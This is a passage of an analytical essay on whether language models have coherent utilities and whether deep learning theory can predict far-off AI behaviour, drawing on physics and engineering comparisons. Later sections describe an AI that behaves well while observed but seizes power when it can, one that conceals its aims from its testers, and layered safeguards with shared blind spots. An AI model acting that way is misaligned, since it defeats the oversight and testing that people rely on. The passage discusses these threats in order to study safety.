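The commenter had not seen any experiments on this and allowed for exceptions, since cells sometimes burn energy to hold a concentration steady or to react quickly to a change. As a fallback, the commenter predicted that anyone who investigated an apparently wasteful reaction would find a purpose for it, and said that finding none would count heavily against the theory. The theory is hard to refute with this test, because biologists can always keep looking for a purpose.

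Biologists had already made a related prediction without using the argument about agents. In 2002 Rafael Ibarra, Jeremy Edwards and Bernhard Palsson calculated the fastest growth on glycerol that the known reactions of *E. coli* would allow. The bacteria grew more slowly at first but evolved to roughly the predicted rate within about 40 days. Optimization succeeded as a predictive tool here, but the researchers knew what natural selection would favour in their flasks, whereas nobody knows the equivalent for a future AI.

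### Do advance predictions count for more?

Philosophers have long disagreed about Ngo's standard, and their favourite example is the periodic table. In 1871 Dmitri Mendeleev predicted several undiscovered elements. He expected the one below silicon to have an atomic weight of 72 and a density of 5.5 grams per cubic centimetre. Clemens Winkler discovered it in 1886 and named it germanium, and the modern values are 72.6 and 5.3. Chemists had already found two of the others, gallium and scandium. The table also fitted more than 60 elements that Mendeleev already knew about, and philosophers disagree about whether the three new ones supported it more than any three of those did.

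John Stuart Mill and John Maynard Keynes thought that the date of a discovery can't affect how well it supports a theory, because support depends on the logical relation between the theory and the evidence. Patrick Maher argued in 1988 that a successful prediction is also evidence about the predictor's method. Someone who correctly lists the results of 99 coin tosses beforehand almost certainly has a special claim to know the hundredth, while someone who writes the same list after watching the tosses does not.

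John Worrall takes a position between these, judging evidence by whether the theorist used it to build the theory. By this standard, Mercury's orbit counts in full as evidence for general relativity, since Einstein did not tune the theory to fit it. Worrall and Eric Scerri also argued that chemists gave Mendeleev as much credit for fitting the known elements as for predicting new ones. The historian Stephen Brush found that discoveries of the elements he predicted did help get the periodic law into textbooks. Some of Mendeleev's predictions failed, including two elements lighter than hydrogen that don't exist.

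Worrall's position is the most convincing, and it supports Yudkowsky's point that known facts can be evidence. But it doesn't help expected utility theory much, because people can choose the utilities after seeing the behaviour. When an experiment rules this out, humans often fail the test. In 1979 Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky reported that 82 per cent of people preferred a certain 2,400 Israeli pounds to a gamble with a 33 per cent chance of 2,500, a 66 per cent chance of 2,400 and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. If nothing has a utility of 0, this means that

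0.34 · u(2,400) > 0.33 · u(2,500)

Yet 83 per cent preferred a 33 per cent chance of 2,500 to a 34 per cent chance of 2,400, which implies the opposite. No choice of utilities fits both answers. This doesn't refute Yudkowsky, who claimed only a rough fit, but it does show that a species can be capable enough to reach the Moon without satisfying the axioms.

### Do language models have coherent preferences?

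Four years after the debate, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for utility functions in 23 language models. They wrote 500 outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10 per cent fall in global poverty, and asked the models to choose between pairs of them. They put each question in both orders, usually ten times, and fitted the answers with

P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

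where μ is an outcome's average utility, σ is its spread, and Φ converts a position on a bell curve into a probability. If two outcomes are 1 unit apart and each has a spread of 0.7, the model should choose the better one about 84 per cent of the time.

The formula fitted larger models better. The largest models' preferences formed a cycle (A over B, B over C, C over A) in fewer than 1 per cent of triples, compared with the 25 per cent expected from random answers. Larger models also gave a gamble, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, a utility closer to the average utility of its possible results. In open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

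These results support part of Yudkowsky's prediction, which he made before they were available. But a model could also give consistent answers by reproducing a ranking that most human writers share, since few people would rank a kayak above a cure for a disease. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that shared training data explains why the utilities of larger models resemble one another. Their experiments mainly test whether a model's stated preferences fit a utility function, and a model could pass that test without acting on one.

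The sizes of the utilities are less reliable than their order. Mazeika and colleagues calculated that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. A reader reran part of the experiment with a template that also stated who would die under each option, and the preferences between nationalities and religions became much weaker. The original results had been stable across languages, typing errors and small changes in wording, but none of those variations made clear what would happen to the people in the other option.

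Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, devised a harder test. If a model prefers A to B, it should also prefer an improved version of A to B. They took 100 of the outcomes, wrote seven versions of each from worst to best, and had models choose between each version and 30 fixed alternatives. For each pairing of an outcome with an alternative, a model passed if its chance of choosing the outcome never fell as the outcome improved. On average the models ranked the versions correctly against each other 97.3 per cent of the time, but passed on only 59.5 per cent of the pairings. In an example from MINT Lab's summary of the research, also titled *Incoherent Values?*, GLM-4.5 had to choose between saving an alligator and making a person happy for ten minutes. It became less likely to choose the happiness when the happiness rose from mild to ordinary, and again when it rose from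 as intense as ever before to more intense than ever.

Coherence did not rise steadily with size among three versions of GPT-5.4, though it did rise when the models could reason before answering.

| Model | Passed without reasoning | Passed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

The test is strict in that a single small dip counts as a failure, although most of the curves rose overall. It is also lenient, because a model that always chose the same side would pass without responding to the improvements at all. Claude Opus 4.6, which had the highest score, had notably flat curves. The evidence that models are not fully coherent is therefore stronger than the evidence that coherence doesn't grow with scale, which comes mainly from one family of models.

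Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested whether the sizes of preferences are consistent, as well as their order. They asked six models how much a customer would pay for flights, apartments and hotel rooms. If one room is worth $200 to the customer and another $150, the two should be equally attractive when the first costs $50 more. When the models were asked directly for this price difference, their answers persistently differed from the ones implied by their separate valuations. However, the models were estimating someone else's preferences, so this is evidence about their judgement and not about their own goals.

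### From preferences to behaviour

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) came closer to testing Yudkowsky's prediction, which was about what an AI will do. Zhou and Ackerman first confirmed that fitted utilities predicted 94.4 per cent of the choices left out of the fit. They then gave seven models writing tasks, such as essays and translations, and told them that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if their work won a competition. Judges who didn't know which outcome was on offer preferred the work done for a highly ranked outcome 51.2 per cent of the time, no better than chance. The models could have done better, because urging them to make an effort produced work that won 76.8 per cent of comparisons.

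An agent that maximizes expected utility should work harder for an outcome it values, unless it doubts that the sponsor exists or that extra effort would help. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) makes the general point that agents with the same preferences can act differently if they expect different consequences. So although Zhou and Ackerman's result shows that a ranking fitted to the models' answers can be useless for predicting how hard they will work, it doesn't prove that the models lack utilities.

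Other experiments have found a closer connection. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that how persistently models worked on a task that led to a donation depended on who would receive the donation. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) estimates models' utilities from their choices between actions with uncertain results, and finds that these utilities describe the models' later actions much better than the models' stated preferences do.

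To test the money-pump argument itself, researchers could train models on tasks where inconsistent choices lose reward, then check whether the models' choices also became more consistent in unrelated situations. If they did not, there would be much less reason to expect training to turn more capable models into expected utility maximizers.

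## Whether physics is a fair standard for deep learning

Physics has a few theories with enormous reach, while most formulas in deep learning have been tested over only a few orders of magnitude. Some people who worry about advanced AI draw a conclusion about safety from this contrast. Their reasoning goes roughly as follows:

1. Mature sciences have theories with long reach.
2. Deep learning has few such theories, or none.
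3. People can safely use AI systems much more capable than today's only if they have a theory that reaches that far.
4. So nobody is yet justified in being confident about how such systems will behave.

The conclusion is largely right, but the comparison with physics is not what makes it right.

### Gravitation is an unusual case

People cite Newton's law of gravitation because it predicted so well. Comparing one of the most successful theories in physics with a typical theory from a young field makes the young field look worse than it is. Simon and colleagues note that every branch of physical science breaks down outside some range of conditions. In several branches that range is narrow.

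Seismologists understand a good deal about how rocks slip along a fault, but their forecasts of when an earthquake will happen can be wrong by years. Earthquakes of about magnitude 6 had struck Parkfield, California, about every 22 years, so in 1985 the US Geological Survey forecast another by 1993, but it came in 2004.

Fusion research resembles deep learning even more closely. Physicists know the equations for a hot plasma in a magnetic field, but turbulence makes them too hard to solve for a whole reactor. To design ITER, a large experimental reactor under construction in France, they fitted a power law with eight exponents to measurements from smaller machines. It predicts that ITER will hold its heat for about 3.7 seconds, compared with roughly a second or less in the earlier machines. A project costing many billions of euros therefore depends partly on extrapolating a fitted scaling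 law, and the predicted time is less than ten times the longest in those machines.

Only some theories in some mature sciences make far-reaching predictions. A field can lack such theories and still be a good science. But this doesn't make AI any more predictable, so the argument still depends on what deep learning theory can do and what safety requires.

### The case that a theory is emerging

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon et al., April 2026, revised November) argues that deep learning lacks a scientific theory only temporarily. It gives five lines of evidence: solvable toy networks, simplifying limits such as infinite width, simple empirical laws, rules for hyperparameters, and behaviour that very different networks share.

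When different networks behave alike, there is more hope of predicting how new ones will behave, because a result that doesn't depend on a network's details should carry over. Diffusion models, which make images by gradually removing noise, can have different architectures and still produce nearly identical pictures from the same starting noise. As language models improve, their internal representations become more like those of vision models. But Simon and colleagues cite recent work showing that this apparent convergence depends heavily on how researchers measure similarity, and they don't know how widely it holds.

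One of their examples does have very long reach. In the two-parameter network with output abx, doubling a and halving b leaves the output unchanged. Because of this symmetry, gradient descent in very small steps keeps

a² − b²

constant. If a starts at 2 and b at 1, the difference stays at 3 throughout training. If the data call for a multiplier of 6, a has to end at about 2.77 and b at about 2.16, the only positive pair with a product of 6 and the right difference. Similar laws hold for parts of transformers, whatever the data or the size of the network. Real training breaks them slightly, because its steps are finite and its batches random, but theorists can predict how.

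Few people want to know a² − b², though, and predictions of the quantities they do care about hold over a much smaller range. Forecasts of the loss have worked over about four orders of magnitude in compute, and rules for the learning rate have worked over about two in model size. There is no comparable theory of how a new model will behave.

Simon and colleagues also set seven aims for the theory they hope to see. Progress towards them is uneven.

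| Aim | What it requires | Progress so far |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamental | Derive results from the equations of training | Done for simplified networks |
| Mathematical | Make exact quantitative statements | Largely done |
| Predictive | Make claims that experiments can check | Done for the loss and some settings |
| Comprehensive | Cover training, internal features and performance together | Separate theories cover separate parts |
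| Intuitive | Explain simply why training works | Partly done, mostly with toy networks |
| Useful | Guide tuning, the choice of data and safety work | Mostly limited to tuning |
| Humble | State where the theory stops working | Error estimates exist for a few theories |

Simon and colleagues also answer sceptics who think researchers would have found a theory by now if there were one. They argue that deep learning's practical success is recent, so theorists have only lately had much to measure, and that major sciences usually took several decades to develop. Other sceptics think toy networks are too primitive to explain large language models. Simon and colleagues reply that a "local theory" of one component can be useful without a theory of the whole model. Both replies give reasonable grounds to expect a better theory one day, but a developer deciding this year whether to release a model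 has to do so without one.

### A critical review and a partial retraction

*Quick Paper Review*, posted on the forum LessWrong shortly after the paper, argues that there is a stronger case for some theory of deep learning than for a broad or useful one. According to the review, the field has mostly explained known results after the fact and has produced little of practical value apart from the rules for hyperparameters. The field also doesn't try to work out which algorithm a particular network has learned, so nobody could use its theory to audit a model.

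Three days later the reviewer partly withdrew this verdict in *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*. The reviewer had credited the rules for hyperparameter transfer to one brilliant person, Greg Yang, but then learned that they grew out of earlier research on how signals travel through a network before training. If each layer multiplies a signal by 1.1 on average, 100 layers multiply it by nearly 14,000, while at 0.9 per layer only about 1/38,000 of it is left. Theorists calculated which starting weights keep each layer's factor close to 1, and how deep a network could be before training would fail. In 2018 researchers at Google used this theory to train an image classifier with 10,000 layers, although the extra layers did not make it more accurate.

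The reviewer now credits this tradition with falsifiable predictions that people have confirmed in practice, but says that a theory of why trained networks generalize, why particular architectures work and which features networks learn is still "far from established". This seems a fair summary of the field.

### A theory of data

Theories of training may fall short because they leave out too much about the data. In 2016 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues randomly relabelled the photographs in a standard dataset, so that a frog might be labelled a lorry. Ordinary image classifiers still learned the labels almost perfectly, though the labels followed no pattern that could apply to new photographs. The architecture and learning rule were the same as for correctly labelled photographs. A theory based only on these two must predict the same performance on new photographs in both cases, so it must be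 wrong about one of them.

A commenter on the review argued that sophisticated theory has struggled with large language models because most of the complexity is in their data. Jesse Hoogland, who works on singular learning theory, also thinks data matters most. In a 2025 talk, *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, he pointed out that one architecture trained on different data gives completely different models, while different architectures trained on the same data often learn very similar representations. He added that methods for making models safe are mostly ordinary training methods with different data. For example, a model gets its general abilities by learning to predict the next word of internet text, and one form of safety training applies the same method to well-chosen example conversations.

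The reviewer objected that the learning procedure must matter too, since a rock can't generalize from any amount of data, and asked why a theory of data should be useful in practice if theories of learning have not been. The first objection is correct but minor, since the networks in use all learn well. The second is more serious, because a theory of data hardly exists. For example, writing Ruby is obviously more like writing Python than like designing a jet turbine, but the commenter concedes that it isn't clear how to work this out from the three tasks' loss functions alone. Forecasters need such a measure of similarity to know how far a new task is from the training data.

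Simon and colleagues want a theory of data and a theory of how networks learn from it. They suggest that a model may draw on only a few statistics of its data, which researchers could try to identify. Cagnetta and colleagues made a start by predicting a scaling exponent from two measured properties of text. Researchers could not have used those two properties to predict that training a chatbot on insecure code could make it malicious.

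A theory of data for language models would also have to cover a lot about people. Rogers (2026), in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, argues that language models must rely on people because much of what they represent is human knowledge. A program that learns a game can generate new examples without limit by playing, but when a language model generates more examples of a format, such as summaries, the facts in them still have to come from people.

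### How networks differ from planets

AI developers change their architectures, data and training methods every year, whereas the planets did not change while Newton studied them. A theory of deep learning that takes five years to work out may describe networks that nobody uses any more. Within months of the arrival of reasoning models, for instance, benchmark scores were rising faster than earlier trends.

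Other differences make deep learning easier to study. Researchers know the equations, have every number on record, and can repeat a training run with a single change, whereas astronomers can't rerun the Solar System without Jupiter. Turbulent flow is hard to predict even though its equations are known, but the engineers who studied it didn't have the speed of every parcel of fluid on record.

People also design networks, so they can change a network until a theory applies to it, which Newton could not do with the planets. Engineers do this when they rescale a wide network for hyperparameter transfer. In principle, developers could go further and accept worse performance to get a network whose behaviour they can predict.

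These advantages help theories of training more than theories of behaviour. Training follows known equations, but a model's behaviour depends heavily on what people wrote in its training data, which nobody has equations for.

### Soares on the first real attempt

Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in 2023 that AI researchers used to try to understand minds but now engineer large networks without much understanding. He thinks that making AI safe will require a theory of how artificial minds work, and that the theory will have to work the first time people rely on it when the stakes are high.

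He compares the problem to choosing a dictator. Suppose a country wants to make Bob its dictator, and first makes him mock dictator of a town. Bob knows that the townspeople are watching and can still overpower him, so his good conduct there is weak evidence of what he would do with an army. Similarly, an AI that behaves well in a laboratory might behave differently once it had a real chance to take power. Researchers could try to reproduce the state of mind it would have then, but they would need the theory to know whether they had succeeded, which is a version of the extrapolator's circle.

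Soares also uses Newton's law as a warning. It passed a vast number of tests, and only small discrepancies, such as the one in Mercury's orbit, hinted at a problem before the law failed at high speeds.

In *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that people sometimes get complicated things right the first time, as with the Moon landing. They usually do so by practising where less is at stake, in conditions similar enough to teach them what they need. Two months before Apollo 11 landed, the crew of Apollo 10 flew a lander to within about 15 kilometres of the Moon's surface and back. Carlsmith thinks the main worry is that AI may not allow this kind of practice.

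Even a theory's first test in a new regime can be safe if people can correct a failure. In 1977 the US Navy launched a satellite to test an atomic clock for what became GPS. Relativity implied that the clock would gain about 38 microseconds a day in orbit, and light travels more than 11 kilometres in 38 microseconds. Because some of those involved doubted the prediction, engineers built in a correction that they could switch on from the ground, so a wrong prediction would have done little harm. They ran the clock without the correction for about 20 days, found that the prediction was right to within 1 per cent, and switched the correction on.

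### Engineering before theory

In December 2017 Ali Rahimi, a researcher at Google, told a major AI conference that machine learning had become alchemy, full of tricks that worked but that nobody understood. LeCun, who then led AI research at Facebook, replied in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS* that inventions have almost always come before the theory that explains them, as the telescope came before optics, the steam engine before thermodynamics and the aeroplane before aerodynamics. He wrote that attacking the field for its lack of theory was "like criticizing James Watt for not being Carnot or Helmholtz". He also warned against insisting on theory first, because researchers had once abandoned neural networks for more than ten years, partly because nobody could guarantee that training would succeed.

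The Wright brothers developed their aeroplane in small steps. Their 1901 glider produced only about a third of the lift they had calculated from published figures, so they tested around 200 small wings in a home-made wind tunnel. They practised steering on hundreds of glides before adding an engine in 1903. Ludwig Prandtl published his theory of lift for wings of finite span only in 1918.

Steam engines are a less comforting example. Hoogland describes a boiler explosion on a passenger boat at Norwich in 1817 that killed ten people. A committee of Parliament then recommended pressure tests, wrought iron instead of cast iron, and safety valves that would open at no more than a third of the pressure the boiler had withstood in its test. Thermodynamics came decades later, and Hoogland thinks AI now needs a similar advance in theory.

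But thermodynamics mainly explained how efficient an engine could be. To find out whether a boiler will burst, engineers calculate the stress in its wall, which for a thin cylinder is

σ = pr/t

where p is the pressure above that of the air outside, r is the radius and t is the thickness of the wall. A boiler 1.2 metres wide, with walls 1 centimetre thick and a pressure of 5 atmospheres, has a stress of about 30 megapascals. Wrought iron breaks at around 300. This safety factor of ten allows for rust, weak joints and poor iron, none of which the engineer has to predict exactly. A safety margin can therefore make up for a good deal of missing theory, though not all of it. The engineer still has to know the load on the metal and how the stress grows with it.

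Many people also died while engineers learned from accidents. Boiler explosions on American steamboats killed about 2,500 people between 1816 and 1848. Still, everyone could see that a boiler had exploded, and other engineers always survived to learn from it.

### When small steps are available

Engineers can't rely on trial and error if failures stay hidden. *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (Windows on Theory, 2018) says cryptography was like alchemy until Claude Shannon, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman gave it a mathematical basis. The designer of a cipher may never hear that someone has broken it. Germany used Enigma machines throughout the Second World War while the Allies read many of the messages. An AI that concealed its aims would create the same problem, because its developers would see the same test results as from a safe AI.

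Proceeding in small steps works for many of the failures seen so far. If a chatbot flatters its users, developers can notice and retrain it. If they train the next model with ten times the compute, they are extrapolating by only one order of magnitude. But unlike the pressure in a boiler, which shows how close the boiler is to bursting, compute doesn't show how close a model is to misbehaving. A small increase in compute could greatly change what the model can do or hide.

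Another approach is to avoid the situation Soares fears. Carlsmith defines a "first critical try" as the first time AI could take power from humanity if it tried. He thinks people should try to prevent any single AI from reaching that position, by keeping power widely distributed and defences strong. Preventing a group of AIs from reaching it together would be harder, because people would probably depend on some AIs to restrain the others. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* proposes concentrating on catching and fixing misalignment, even if nobody knows how to prevent it.

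Layered safeguards can serve as a kind of safety factor. If three safeguards each miss one dangerous act in ten and fail independently, together they will miss one in a thousand. If they all miss the same acts, together they will still miss one in ten. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) therefore examines to what extent different alignment techniques fail under the same conditions.

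Safety therefore doesn't always require a theory with long reach. A theory with short reach can be enough if each new system is close enough to the last and developers can detect and reverse its failures. Soares may be right that no such series of steps leads to an AI that could overpower everyone. Carlsmith's distinctions clarify the disagreement but don't settle it.

### Judging a field and making a decision

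Gravitation is an unfair standard for judging how good a science deep learning is, and pipe flow or fusion research would be a better one. Compared with those fields, deep learning theory has done respectably, producing useful empirical laws, some derivations and a few advance predictions. Even its critics ask for less than a theory like Newton's. Rahimi, in *Response to Yann LeCun*, wrote that mathematics for its own sake would not help, and asked for simple experiments and simple theorems.

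Someone deciding whether to build or release a particular system needs a different standard, which depends on what could go wrong. Aviation regulators generally require an aircraft's wings to withstand one and a half times the greatest load expected in service, and they would not relax this rule even if aerodynamics were a young science. Similarly, according to *Google AI Expert*, Rahimi was willing to accept alchemy for photo-sharing services, but thought AI had become too important to society to develop that way.

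A company needs almost no theory to use a model for summarizing emails, because it can test the model on emails and withdraw it if it does badly. But before putting a far more capable model in charge of a power grid, the company needs to know how the model will act in emergencies that no test can fully reproduce. No theory of deep learning can predict this, so confidence is not yet justified for any system whose failures people could not notice or reverse in time.

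The same standard of evidence applies to confident predictions of disaster. Soares expects AIs to end up caring about odd by-products of their training, which is also an extrapolation far beyond the evidence. But uncertainty is a stronger reason for caution than for going ahead. An unsure developer can wait or run more tests, and although this has drawbacks, nobody could undo a failure of the kind Soares describes.
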